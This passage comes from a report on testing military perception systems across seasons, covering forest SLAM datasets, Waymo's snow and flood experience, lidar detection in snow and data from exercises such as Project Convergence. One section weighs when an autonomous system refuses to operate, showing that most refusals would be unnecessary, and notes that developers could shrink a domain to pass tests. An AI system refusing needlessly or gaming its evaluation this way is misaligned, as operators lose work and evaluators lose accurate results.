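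| Method | Lower half, summer | Lower half, winter | Error, summer | Error, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 56% | 1.8% | 0.7–1.0% | 1.3–2.5% |
| cuVSLAM | 74.5% | 0.8% | 1.3–1.9% | 1.9–7.4% |
| DROID-SLAM | 41% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 2.2–43.7% |

DROID-SLAM's best winter results were better than its summer ones and came mostly from plowed roads, rough snowbanks and snow with vehicle tracks. The backward-facing camera also lost fewer patches in winter, because its view included the robot's own tracks. The problem is therefore flat, untouched snow, not winter in general. An army scout driving alone across a field of fresh snow would face this problem constantly, but it might hardly affect the fourth vehicle in a convoy.

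### Using a summer map in winter

Five of the nine methods can find their position on a map from an earlier run. Boxan and colleagues made maps from runs in June, October and January, then tested each map on runs from August, November and March, so each map had one test in its own season and two in others.

The lidar method 2Fast-2Lamaa did best, with an error above 2 percent in only two combinations, both involving winter. WILN finished most of its runs, but its error reached 44.5 percent when it used a summer map in winter. That result counts as a success under the researchers' definition, although an error that large would leave a supply robot lost. Radar Teach and Repeat lost its position at the start of nearly every test with winter data.

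Neither camera method worked on any new run. ORB-SLAM3 lost its position within 100 meters, and cuVSLAM never found it. Both failed even when the map was from June and the run was from August, so seasonal change can't be the whole explanation. Without the tests within a season, the researchers could easily have blamed the failures on snow.

These results seem to contradict the earlier table because the two tests used different scoring rules. In the earlier test, the stereo camera method, also ORB-SLAM3, had the lowest drift in four of the nine runs, but it could continue without the January map and correct itself by recognizing places within the new run. The later test counted only its ability to use the January map. An army that read only one of the two results could misjudge what the camera can do.

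Lidar also had trouble with old maps. In March 2025 the team had the robot repeat the Blue route using recordings that were 4, 44 and 113 days old. With the oldest, the lidar method failed between snowbanks up to 3 meters high. It worked again once the team set it to ignore everything less than about 2.6 meters above the ground, which left the treetops. This fix needs a scanner with a high enough field of view, and it would not help on open tundra.

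Lidar was clearly the most dependable of the outward-looking sensors in this forest. Armies may still want cameras, because an enemy could detect a lidar's laser light.

### Repeated routes on public roads

Researchers had repeated routes on city streets for years before FoMo. *1 Year, 1000km*, by Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues, describes driving a 10 km route through central Oxford more than 100 times between May 2014 and December 2015. Even in the city the route changed, as roadworks forced detours and one junction with traffic lights became a roundabout.

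The satellite positions were too unreliable for comparing drives made months apart, but the team had kept the raw recordings. Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues later used these recordings to calculate positions accurate to centimeters for 72 of the drives (*Real-time Kinematic Ground Truth for the Oxford RobotCar Dataset*, 2020). An army that stored all its raw sensor data could likewise improve its ground truth years later.

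*Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions* (2017) compares Oxford images taken in nine conditions with a map from a single drive. One method located 94 percent of the snow images and 96 percent of the overcast summer images to within 5 meters, but only 4 percent of the night images. Season mattered little because building fronts, which look much the same all year, filled most of the pictures.

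The same benchmark includes a route in Pittsburgh with more greenery. The method located 65 percent of the images taken in urban areas there but only 21 percent of those taken in parks. It located 67 percent of images when the trees were bare, as they were on the map, and 36 percent when they were in leaf. The park results are the better guide for an army that expects to fight in woods and fields.

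*Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) contains 44 drives recorded in Toronto between November 2020 and November 2021, most of them on one route. Burnett, Wu and colleagues (2022) used seven of the drives to compare radar with lidar in *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping*. To their surprise, lidar was more accurate even in a snowstorm, with ice blocking a quarter of the lidar's view.

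That finding held on an easy suburban route. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) added 60 drives on nine other routes and found that many leading methods performed much worse on the harder ones. 2Fast-2Lamaa's error was also higher in the forest, at 1.4 percent in Forêt Montmorency compared with 0.3 percent on the Toronto data, though the error measures differ somewhat.

The Toronto dataset has labels for cars, cyclists and pedestrians only in recordings from sunny weather. Anyone who wants to know how a target detector's score changes over the year would have to label the snow and rain images first.

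The third road dataset, *4Seasons* (Wenzel, Wang and colleagues, 2020), contains more than 350 km of recordings from nine kinds of surroundings in and around Munich, from a parking garage to open farmland. A later benchmark, also titled *4Seasons* (Wenzel, Yang and colleagues, 2023), tested how precisely software could place the images on earlier maps. The best method overall placed 69 percent of images within 10 cm on a loop around an industrial area, but only 8 percent in the countryside.

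The difference between the industrial and countryside results looks like an effect of the site, but the season differed too. The industrial test run took place on a May evening and the countryside run on a snowy January afternoon. The benchmark also includes a business campus that the team recorded in the snow that same afternoon, where the method placed 38 percent, so snow alone does not explain the countryside result. The repetitive farmland probably accounts for much of the rest.

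### One forest and one winter

Repeating a route controls for the site, but it tests only one. The results from Forêt Montmorency apply to a snowy conifer forest with plowed roads and could be quite different in a birch wood, on tundra or in a village.

The forest study also covers just one winter. Twelve deployments are too few to be sure of encountering rare weather, and the researchers can't tell which results were typical of winter and which were specific to 2024–25. For example, most of the 62 times the robot got partly stuck in snow happened in a single January deployment, and only a second year could show whether that was normal.

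After a full year, testers can repeat the month in which they started and look for changes in the results that may come from aging sensors, new software or growing trees instead of the season. FoMo's runs in November 2024 and November 2025 nearly allowed this check, but the last run took place in rain and darkness. Equipment can change within a year. The Toronto team upgraded its radar's software partway through, and the Quebec team did the same with its satellite receivers.

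None of these projects was designed to record military vehicles. Their main tests measure whether a robot can determine its position, so they give only indirect evidence about detecting a tank. A detector may not need texture on the ground in front of it, and a dark vehicle can stand out well against the same flat snow that causes camera-based navigation to fail.

An army could fill this gap by parking a few vehicles at surveyed positions beside the route. It would have to move the vehicles between runs and keep some stretches of the route out of the training data. Otherwise a detector could memorize the roadside, as detectors partly did in the Night Vision directorate's valley.

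### What a year-round route would cost an army

The Quebec team spent 35 days in the field. Besides getting stuck, the robot had 18 small collisions, mostly with boulders and small trees, and also hit a gate and a signpost. Battery failures cut three deployments short. The robot used about twice as much power on tracks in winter as on wheels in summer. One camera's automatic exposure failed in the January cold, and the camera recorded only white images.

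An army would probably want to drive the route more often. If patchy snow lasts five days, a vehicle that drives every 30 days has a 17 percent chance of recording it, compared with 71 percent for one that drives every week. Driving twice a week, the average in Oxford, would make recording the snow nearly certain.

A crew of four driving the route once a week would cost roughly $208,000 a year, assuming $1,000 per person per day. Adding Rana and colleagues' $150,000 for a vehicle with sensors brings the first year to about $360,000 for one test center and $1.1 million for all three US centers. Repairs, labeling and data storage would be extra. At the four terabytes an hour that DARPA's RACER vehicles recorded, a one-hour drive each week would produce about 208 terabytes a year. A spare vehicle would also be wise, since a breakdown during the thaw means waiting a year for the next thaw.

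These sums are small for a program that buys armored vehicles, but there appears to be no public account of an army using a vehicle to record data all year at any test center. The three-season Abrams trial at Fort Greely came closest, though its purpose was to test the tank. One likely reason for the lack of year-long recording is that each customer pays the centers for a particular test, while a year of recordings would benefit many programs a little.

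The centers already have much of what the Quebec team had to bring or build, including surveyed courses, weather stations, mechanics and recovery vehicles. They also have trucks that cross the ranges every week for other work. Fitting a sealed set of sensors to one of those trucks would save most of the cost of a crew, and the truck would be out on the range whenever the thaw came.

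## Winter and bad-weather testing by civilian self-driving programs

Companies that run driverless taxis also need to know how their software performs in snow, fog and heavy rain. Unlike an army, they can wait to deploy their cars until they are satisfied, and take them off the road whenever a storm approaches. The main example is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It offers public rides in 14 US cities and has driven more than 200 million miles autonomously.

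### Stating where and when a car may drive

A company first states its vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it intends the vehicle to work. California's regulations define the domain by area, road type, speed, weather, time of day and any other limits. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists every type of road, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog in its California domain. The only weather exclusion it states is for driverless operation during "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway."

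Falling snow is therefore within the domain as long as little of it settles. The statement doesn't define "widespread", so two dispatchers could disagree about a city with plowed avenues and snow-covered side streets. The wording has not changed since March 2025 and also applies to the Ojai, a newer van that Waymo equipped for harsher winters.

Waymo can also set narrower limits for some or all of its cars at particular times, places or kinds of weather. It designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe, if they still meet conditions outside those limits. According to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, European rules also require a vehicle to make such a maneuver when it reaches its limits, and regulators there approve the weather limits along with the vehicle.

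### From Lake Tahoe to Denver

Waymo's engineers first took cars to the snow near Lake Tahoe in 2012, when the company was still a Google project, and returned in 2017, according to Fortune (2017). Ford tested the winter before that second trip at Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test town, where it had its cars find their position from landmarks above the snow. The Quebec researchers' fix of matching treetops instead of snowbanks relies on the same idea.

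Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the company's current method, which sorts winter roads into types, including icy, plowed, slushy, lightly dusted with snow, and marked with tire tracks. Engineers then collect data in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada, and train the software to tell snow, slush, ice and bare road apart. Waymo's road types are much closer to what a camera tester needs than the snow entry in the Army's 2008 draft.

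On closed courses, Waymo's engineers make cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation they can add snow to streets that rarely get any, such as Bourbon Street in New Orleans. The test cars carry the same sensors as the cars that drive autonomously, so the engineers can check simulated weather against real recordings (Waymo, 2022).

By late 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall. Waymo gives no count of interventions for the snowy miles. *Is Waymo ready for winter?* reports that snow often makes up less than 5 percent of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent.

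Waymo began mapping and testing in Denver in September 2025. Some cars had an employee in the driver's seat, and others later drove empty. Employees rode in the new vans for more than a month before the public could (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). Public rides began on September 2, 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Every stage took place in order, but little snow fell. Metzger reported that Denver was having its "hottest, driest winter in nearly a century", so the cars got little practice in snow. The city averages about 56 inches of snow a year, while no earlier Waymo city got more than about five. At the opening, the company did not say whether its cars would drive in snow.

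Denver7 quoted Waymo as saying that the whole fleet benefits from whatever one vehicle learns, including lessons from snowstorms in Minneapolis. That is reasonable for software running on identical sensors, but less convincing for local matters such as which streets a city plows first. A Waymo representative told PhillyVoice that the company was still learning how each city responds to snow.

Other cold cities are at earlier stages. Waymo began driving in Minneapolis in November 2025 (Waymo, 2025), and by early October 2026 it was testing cars with no driver in downtown Detroit, according to *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026). Public agencies are trying the technology too. *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (Minnesota Star Tribune, 2026) shows an engineer riding in an autonomous vehicle in mid-December with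 SouthWest Transit, a suburban bus agency near Minneapolis.

### Measurements of what snow does to a detector

Universities publish far more about errors in snow than companies do. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes 75 short drives around Waterloo, Ontario, recorded on three days in March 2018 and February 2019. The car carried eight cameras and a lidar. A labeling company drew three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and other objects in 7,000 lidar scans, each matched with eight camera images.

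The team graded snowfall by how many lidar points near the car a filter removed because they looked like snowflakes, from "light" (25 to 249 points) to "extreme" (750 to 1,500). This is more useful for a perception test than a weather station's snowfall rate because it measures how much the snow interferes with the sensor. The road was covered in snow in 57 drives and bare in 18.

The 7,000 labeled scans, one every 0.3 seconds, cover only 35 minutes of driving, all in one region and on three days. The dataset has no scans from clear weather, so it cannot show by itself how much the snow degrades perception.

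Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) filled that gap in *How Hard is Snow?*. They had more than 400 unused clear-weather recordings that the same car had made around Waterloo on four days in 2018. For each of 74 snowy drives, software looked for a clear drive on the same road, preferably in the same lane and direction. The clear drives also date from the cold months, so the study compares snowy weather with clear weather rather than winter with summer.

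The researchers trained one kind of lidar detector to find cars, using either snowy or clear scans, and tested each version in both kinds of weather. People had labeled only every tenth training scan. In a second round, a trained model labeled the rest, and the researchers trained a new detector on all the scans. The scores are average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training weather | Labels | Score in snow | Score in clear weather |
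|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Human only | 64.2 | 73.5 |
| Snowy | Human only | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Clear | Human and machine | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Snowy | Human and machine | 70.8 | 73.1 |

With human labels only, the detector trained in clear weather scored 9.3 points lower in snow. Training on snow instead recovered 3.2 points, about a third of the loss. Tang and colleagues conclude that snow makes objects look unfamiliar, which training can correct, and that flakes also block or scatter the laser beam, so some information never reaches the detector.

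The split between the two problems is approximate. The researchers could not closely match 21 of the 74 drives, and they paired six of those by the kind of road user present, such as a busy campus crossing with a busy city one. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from differences between the scenes. The study also scored only cars.

Training on snow alone made the detector worse in clear weather, but training on an even mix of snowy and clear scans, with machine labels added, brought it close to the best score in both conditions. An army could use the same method to save money on a year of recordings. In a separate check on the snowy drives, a detector trained with human labels on a tenth of the scans and machine labels on the rest slightly outscored one trained with human labels on every scan, 70.8 to 70.2.

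Transport Canada, the federal transport department, paid for the labeling through a road safety program. The contribution was modest, but it let every developer measure the effect of snow on the same roads.

Comparisons without matched roads can greatly exaggerate that effect. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) tested detectors on the Canadian snow data after training them on KITTI, a clear-weather dataset from Germany. Their four scores for cars ranged from 7 to 18, while detectors trained on the Canadian snow data scored 48 to 57. The paper attributes the low scores to poor generalization to snow, but the German data came from a different lidar, in a different country, with different cars on the road. Tang and colleagues used different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap here was about 40 points and theirs was 9, which suggests that much of the loss had causes other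 than snow.

### Floods and suspended service

Rain is well within Waymo's stated domain, but water that collects on the road has caused the company more public trouble than snow. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The perception software had worked, so the fault was in how the car responded to the water.

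The same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 of its driverless systems. The company was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

Later that month, flooding stranded another car, and Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and Texas with more storms on the way (AP, *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*). On November 18, several cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in an online incident registry, adds that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its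 fleet beforehand but did not pause service until about 11 a.m.

Waymo acted earlier for the next storm, stopping Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23 because of forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

One of the two November pauses was made in advance, and the other happened on the spot. Forecasters and dispatchers who pause service in advance can be wrong about the hour or the neighborhood. A car that stops on its own, safely for its passengers, may still block a junction that a fire engine needs. A company needs both methods, because a forecast can miss a flooded street and a car may detect the water too late.

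The floods also exposed a weakness in how Waymo describes its domain. "All rain" specifies the weather but not the depth of water on the road, which was the hazard and also depends on drains, slopes and tides. Army planners could make the same mistake by approving a vehicle for "snow" when the danger is a snow-filled ditch.

### What an army could copy

An army would do well to approve a detector in stages, first for dry daylight, then for night, light snow and so on. Each stage should require a set number of hours in the relevant condition, spread over several separate days, rather than a fixed period on the calendar. Under a rule such as "complete one winter of testing", a program in Denver would have passed even though it encountered hardly any snow.

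Armies could also learn from how quickly Waymo acted on a single event. Nobody was in the car on April 20, but Waymo's data showed that the car had detected the water, and the company restricted its whole fleet within a day. If Army test vehicles logged their detections, stops and near-misses, testers with time to review the logs would find cases that nobody on the range had noticed.

Other parts of the civilian method would not suit every military vehicle. Waymo maps streets in advance and can remove a flood-prone road from those maps in an afternoon. A similar approach could work for a supply truck on a main road behind the front, but not for a scout vehicle crossing fields.

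Fleet size matters just as much. If a certain kind of slush made up 0.1 percent of driving (an invented figure), a fleet that drove 200 million miles would cover 200,000 miles of it, while the 246 miles of DARPA's third RACER experiment would include about a quarter of a mile. An army with a few prototypes therefore has to seek out rare conditions that Waymo can wait to encounter in ordinary service.

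Robotaxis also face no enemy who could exploit their weather limits. Waymo publishes its limits, and at worst some customers have to travel another way. An opponent who knew that a military vehicle stopped in fog would attack in fog or make smoke. Waymo kept its vehicles off the road before Thanksgiving, but military units often lack that option, since a unit under attack cannot postpone its defense until the roads clear.

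### Whether a military system should decline to operate

An army could state the conditions in which each learned perception system should be used, based on those in which it has done well in tests. Armies accept similar limits for aircraft, whose pilots need a minimum visibility and cloud height for a given type of flight. A commander who knows that a detector has never worked in wet snow can send people to watch a road instead. Without this information, soldiers would have to discover the limits themselves.

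One objection is that the system has to recognize when it has left its domain, which is a perception task with errors of its own. Suppose a vehicle spends 5 percent of its hours outside its domain. Its monitor notices 90 percent of those hours, but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the good ones:

hours declined = (0.05 × 0.90) + (0.95 × 0.05) = 9.25 percent

Slightly more than half of the refusals would be unnecessary, so soldiers would soon learn to override the monitor, even when it was right. Simple instruments such as a visibility meter or a thermometer could help, since they don't fail in the same ways as the detector, but they would not detect that a village was built of an unfamiliar material.

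Stopping can also be the most dangerous choice, for example halfway through a minefield breach. The right response depends on what the system does. A detector that only advises a gunner can stay on outside its domain and display a warning, which does very little harm. A driverless truck can slow down and ask a person to take over, as soldiers at Fort Hood already do on difficult ground, although an enemy may be jamming the radio link. The case for a firm refusal is strongest for a system that picks targets for a weapon, because a mistake could kill civilians or friendly troops.

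For most other systems, a commander should decide whether to continue, because a commander can weigh the risk of a perception error against the risk of stopping. The system should record each override along with the sensor data, since those recordings would cover conditions that the test program lacked. At least the details of the domain would have to be secret.

Developers could also shrink the domain until their product passed, much as firms once designed equipment for the humidity chamber. The US rules for operational testing discourage this, and evaluators could count how often a system refuses to operate. If a detector finds 95 percent of vehicles inside its domain, but that domain covers only 60 percent of January hours in the place where the army expects to fight, the detector will find about 57 percent of the vehicles that pass, and soldiers will have to look for the rest.

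## Military exercises as places to test perception and collect data

Armies get the test scenes that most resemble combat from large exercises, in which thousands of soldiers maneuver against an opposing force and fire blanks. Crews on both sides try to hide, which rarely happens on a test range. But testers lose most of their control over the conditions and often cannot find out why a detector missed something.

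Project Convergence is a series of US Army experiments in connecting sensors, commanders and weapons. The sixth event, Capstone 6, ran from July 20 to 29, 2026, at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert (U.S. Army, *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026). More than 9,700 people took part (Borgeson, *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026). They came from the US 4th Infantry Division, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit (Hürriyet Daily News, *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*). The event focused on a new command network, so perception was only a small part of it.

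### Scenes that are hard to stage on a range

A military exercise can be larger and less predictable than a test-center trial, for which staff might park a dozen replica vehicles in a valley. In one exercise at Fort Irwin, a division fought across about 1,000 square miles against the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which had used DARPA's RACER vehicles there the previous autumn. The regiment makes its own plans, and a British brigade commander told Hürriyet Daily News that this made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation.

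DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes a scout platoon that put sunshades over its Bradley fighting vehicles as a defense against drones. A sunshade changes a vehicle's outline from above and may cover the hot engine deck, which a thermal detector could have learned to use as a cue. Moving Bradleys also raised plumes of fine dust. A detector that relied on these plumes would easily find the vehicles while they were moving but might miss them once they stopped.

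The exercise ended with an attack on a mock town before dawn, with smoke, mortar explosions and soldiers running between buildings. Dawn is close to a thermal crossover, when vehicles are hard to distinguish from the ground in thermal images. The Army's climatic factors do not include buildings, which were also part of the scene.

The opposing force in an exercise can also adapt. If it noticed that drones overlooked vehicles under nets, it could put nets on everything the next day. *Human Agent Interaction for Intelligent Squad Weapon* (Tweedell, 2022) includes changes in an adversary's appearance or tactics among its examples of what can make target recognition fail. Testers on a range can put up a net, but they have more difficulty imitating an opponent looking for the detector's weaknesses.

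Jamming also degrades the image. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that their video broke up until they flew the drone above the jammer's reach. If the detector runs on the ground station, it receives the damaged video, a distribution shift that is missing from data collected over clear radio links. Flying higher avoids the interference but makes vehicles smaller in the image.

### Ground truth, repeat runs and diagnosis

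Soldiers at Capstone 6 carried tablets that showed friendly forces and vehicles in real time, although some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Testers could use position logs from such a system as partial ground truth, but scoring detections requires more precise positions than commanding troops does. A 10-meter error could move the box calculated from the logs completely off a 7-meter vehicle, so a correct detection could count as both a miss and a false alarm.

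A position log doesn't show whether the camera had a view of the vehicle. If the detector reports nothing, it may have missed a tank in the open, or the tank may have been behind a ridge.

Without ground truth, a detection count is weak evidence of how well a system performs. *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG* (Emery, 2026) reports 378 detections during a month-long counter-drone experiment at Yuma, along with 75 turn-backs, 12 engagements and one drone captured on the border. It doesn't report how many drones flew or how many detections were false alarms. If every detection was a different real drone, the system found about 95 percent of the drones if 400 flew, but only 47 percent if 800 did.

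Runs are also difficult to repeat in an exercise. Suppose a detector finds 18 of 20 vehicles in clear air and 12 of 20 in smoke. On a range, testers could repeat the same smoke in front of the same vehicles. In an exercise, soldiers make smoke when they attack, so the vehicles in it are also moving, bunched together and partly behind buildings. Any of these conditions could explain the six extra misses.

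The 4th Infantry Division kept manufacturers out of the training area because it wanted soldiers to fight without contractor support. This was a sensible way to test whether a unit could use the equipment by itself, but DefenseScoop reports that it made faults hard to diagnose. One soldier described a 30-second delay with a Rogue 1 drone, and a spokesperson for Teledyne, the drone's manufacturer, called the account "suspect". An engineer working beside the soldier might have settled the question in minutes.

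Data collection also has lower priority than the mock battle. Drone crews shared airspace with the rest of the division, so they flew short distances in narrow windows of time. At an earlier exercise at Fort Irwin, a commander in the 82nd Airborne Division wanted 42 drones in the air at once but got four, according to DroneXL (2026).

Army planners deliberately accepted the loss of control. Colonel Shaun Conlin, who makes sure that observers are in the right places, told Borgeson that earlier experiments were strictly controlled and did not always show whether a system could withstand combat. That is a good reason to accept less control when testing a command network, but the Army would want controlled tests as well for a detector.

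### What the heat did to Capstone 6

The temperature at Fort Irwin reached 50.5 °C, according to a report in Britain's Telegraph cited by Hürriyet Daily News. If that was the air temperature in the shade, it exceeded the 49 °C that the Army uses to define its hot climatic type. The Wall Street Journal reported a temperature closer to 43 °C that October. The two figures may come from different days or places.

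According to the Journal's account, which the Chinese news site ifeng summarizes in *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not charge. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over failing antennas. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett's drone, an Anduril Bolt-M, was supposed to circle overhead, but the sun forced it down. Bennett told DefenseScoop that the drone overheated if it hovered for long while he searched for targets, so he had to keep it moving.

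Anduril confirmed the overheating. It told the Journal that it had already tested the drone in hot and cold conditions and was now prioritizing performance in extreme environments. A larger, water-cooled hybrid-electric drone worked day and night in the same desert, so the drone's design mattered as well as the weather.

Natural-environment tests have always looked for hardware failures like these, and finding them was useful. But the Army also missed images from the hottest hours because the drones did not record while they were on the ground.

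The loss can also bias a score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector finds 90 percent of vehicles on cool mornings and 60 percent on hot afternoons, and that the unit plans 40 flights in each period with the same number of vehicles in view.

| Afternoon flights grounded by heat | Flights completed | Overall share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 80 | 75% |
| 30 of 40 | 50 | 84% |
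| 40 of 40 | 40 | 90% |

The detector appears to perform better as the drone gets less reliable. Soldiers can introduce the same bias through ordinary good practice. Before one flight at Fort Irwin, an operator had a colleague wipe the dust off the lens. This was right for the mission, but it removed a condition the detector would operate under in longer operations.

Testers could correct for some of this by logging the hour, temperature and cause of each canceled flight, and by reporting a separate score for each temperature range. They could also put a cooled camera on a mast to record in the afternoon while the drones are grounded.

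The flights probably would not have revealed much about learned perception anyway. According to the Journal, soldiers flew without any help from AI and limited flights to half the drones' maximum endurance to save batteries and avoid losing aircraft. DefenseScoop reports that some of the drones offered automatic target tracking, but that soldiers identified targets themselves from the video.

Heat and wind also disrupted the first Project Convergence, at Yuma in 2020. C4ISRNET (2020) reports temperatures of 120 °F (49 °C), aircraft tires that burst on the runway, and many days when crosswinds prevented flying. The general in charge said that if the Army could accomplish its mission there, it could do so "almost anywhere on Earth." Success at Yuma may support that conclusion for tires and radios, but it does not support it for learned perception.

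### Exercises in the cold

The Army's 11th Airborne Division holds a large exercise in Alaska every winter. Moerbe (2026) reports in *JPMRC 26-02 Coming of Age of the Arctic Combat Training Center* that a brigade spent ten days in the Yukon Training Area in 2026, but a winter storm shortened the event by 24 hours. Stopping may well have been right for the soldiers' safety, but any camera teams would have lost a day of recording in heavy weather.

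An Alaskan exercise can cover a wide range of conditions. Janes describes the weather there going from −40 °F with strong wind one week to nearly 40 °F (4 °C) with melting snow the next. During such a thaw, a perception team could record hundreds of vehicles in patchy snow.

The Army also plans a cold-weather event at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, called Northern Operational Resilience and Technology Hardening. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports that it will include experiments with supply robots. Minnesota is cold enough to test batteries and tracks, but its winter sun is higher than the Arctic's. At Camp Ripley the midwinter sun is about 20° high at noon, and a truck 3 meters tall casts a shadow of about 8 meters, compared with 66 meters in interior Alaska. If the robots navigate with cameras, the Army would need another test farther north.

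NATO is running winter trials in northern Norway under the name Task Force X-Arctic. The task force connects drones, ground robots, boats and underwater vehicles so that each can use what the others detect. It had already tried the system off Iceland in June and July and in Portugal in September (Teige, 2026, *NATO’s Drone Network Faces Arctic Winter*). In much of northern Norway the sun does not rise in December, so the winter phase could be a severe test for daylight cameras.

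NATO had published no performance results from the winter phase by December 1, 2026. Even with results, comparing the winter phase with Portugal would be difficult because the site, season and equipment all changed. The full demonstration is due in summer 2027, without the snow and darkness of the winter phase.

The arctic test center at Fort Greely has also sent staff to an exercise on terrain it lacks at home. In early 2025 they joined soldiers from the United States, Canada and Finland for Operation Nanook-Nunalivut in the far north of Canada's Northwest Territories. Schauer reports that the expedition covered nearly 500 miles of tundra and frozen sea ice. Schauer describes the staff's contribution as arctic expertise and mentions no image collection, but a camera on one vehicle averaging 10 miles per hour would have recorded about 50 hours of terrain that rarely appears in public datasets.

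### Models trained and scored at exercises

Soldiers and engineers have trained target-recognition models at several exercises, but public accounts rarely include scores. In November 2025, the 4th Infantry Division used such a model at Ivy Sting 2, one of the division's preparatory events for Capstone 6. The division's commander said his team had spent a week training the model on "hulks", old vehicles used as artillery targets, according to Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025). At that point, the model was good at identifying one target.

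Hulks are convenient because they stay in the same place, but this also makes them poor test objects, since a model could learn the surrounding ground instead of the hulks, as detectors did in the Night Vision directorate's valley. The model may also learn to classify wrecks as tanks, which would not help a commander decide whether a target still needs shelling.

At a joint trial in England in April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States retrained models while their drones were in flight and exchanged the models between the three countries' aircraft, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023). Forces News reports that the retraining was meant to improve results on known vehicles and add new ones. The partners retrained models again at a later trial, which the UK government describes as part of Project Convergence. Neither trial appears to have public scores from before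 and after the retraining. A useful score would also require testing on vehicles that were not used for training.

The clearest figures on how detection models perform in new environments come from operations rather than exercises. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, trained its first models largely on footage from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the models failed to recognize tanks, or anything in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. Scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and companies retrained the models.

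Manson gives no final score or count of targets, and the objects changed along with the background. Still, drops this large are strong evidence that good results in a desert exercise do not carry over to green or snowy terrain. Retraining also took time, which an army might not have in the first days of a war.

A regular series of exercises can provide some of the repetition that a single exercise lacks. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven software through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, on a 90-day cycle of development and testing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

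Four exercises a year would also sample all four seasons, if the corps kept the site and some of the targets the same. But soldiers could easily overlook a fall in recall from 90 to 80 percent. The program hired a company to test the software continuously, which is a better safeguard than relying on soldiers to notice a decline, provided the company gets fresh ground truth from each exercise.

Published results from Scarlet Dragon mostly concern speed. In the first exercise, in 2020, the system found an inflatable tank in the open, and passing the target to a missile unit took 743 minutes. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the same step later took less than a minute. That is a great improvement in communication, but an inflatable tank in the open is a very easy target to recognize.

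### Recording, labeling and owning the data

At Capstone 6, the Army Test and Evaluation Command collected soldiers' comments and paired them with digital records from the command network. If a soldier reported a faulty application, evaluators could look in its logs for the cause. Other observers wrote down lessons about drones, such as how many batteries to carry. These methods work for faults that people notice, but finding a missed tank requires the original video, along with the time, the camera's position and direction, and the weather.

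The recorder's location also affects what video is saved. A recorder on the ground station stores only what gets through the jamming. One on the drone stores the clean video, but an attack drone destroys it on impact, and a crash may too. In an exercise, a unit could put recorders on the drones it expects to recover and also save the video received on the ground. Comparing the two would show what the jamming had removed.

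People then have to label the images. For the 2020 event at Yuma, the Army used more than 3.5 million images of friendly and opposing vehicles. If labeling each image took ten seconds, one person would need almost five years of full-time work. Maven's managers first asked service members to volunteer, but Manson says their labels were inconsistent and some scrawled expletives on the pictures. Labeling still causes problems, and the agency that now runs part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labeling work.

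The best time to label exercise images is within days of taking them, while crews still remember where they hid. Prompt labeling would have been especially important for one cavalry squadron that tested drones at Fort Irwin, because the Army was about to disband it. The squadron held its last formation about a week after its scouts showed reporters their drones.

Security rules limit who can do this work, because footage from an exercise may show new equipment, jamming methods or an ally's vehicles. The Army blurred the placards in one photograph from Capstone 6 before releasing it, but blurred patches in training images would give a model another false pattern to learn. Scarlet Dragon's organizers used a network with separate compartments so that they could share some datasets with companies and allies while restricting access to others.

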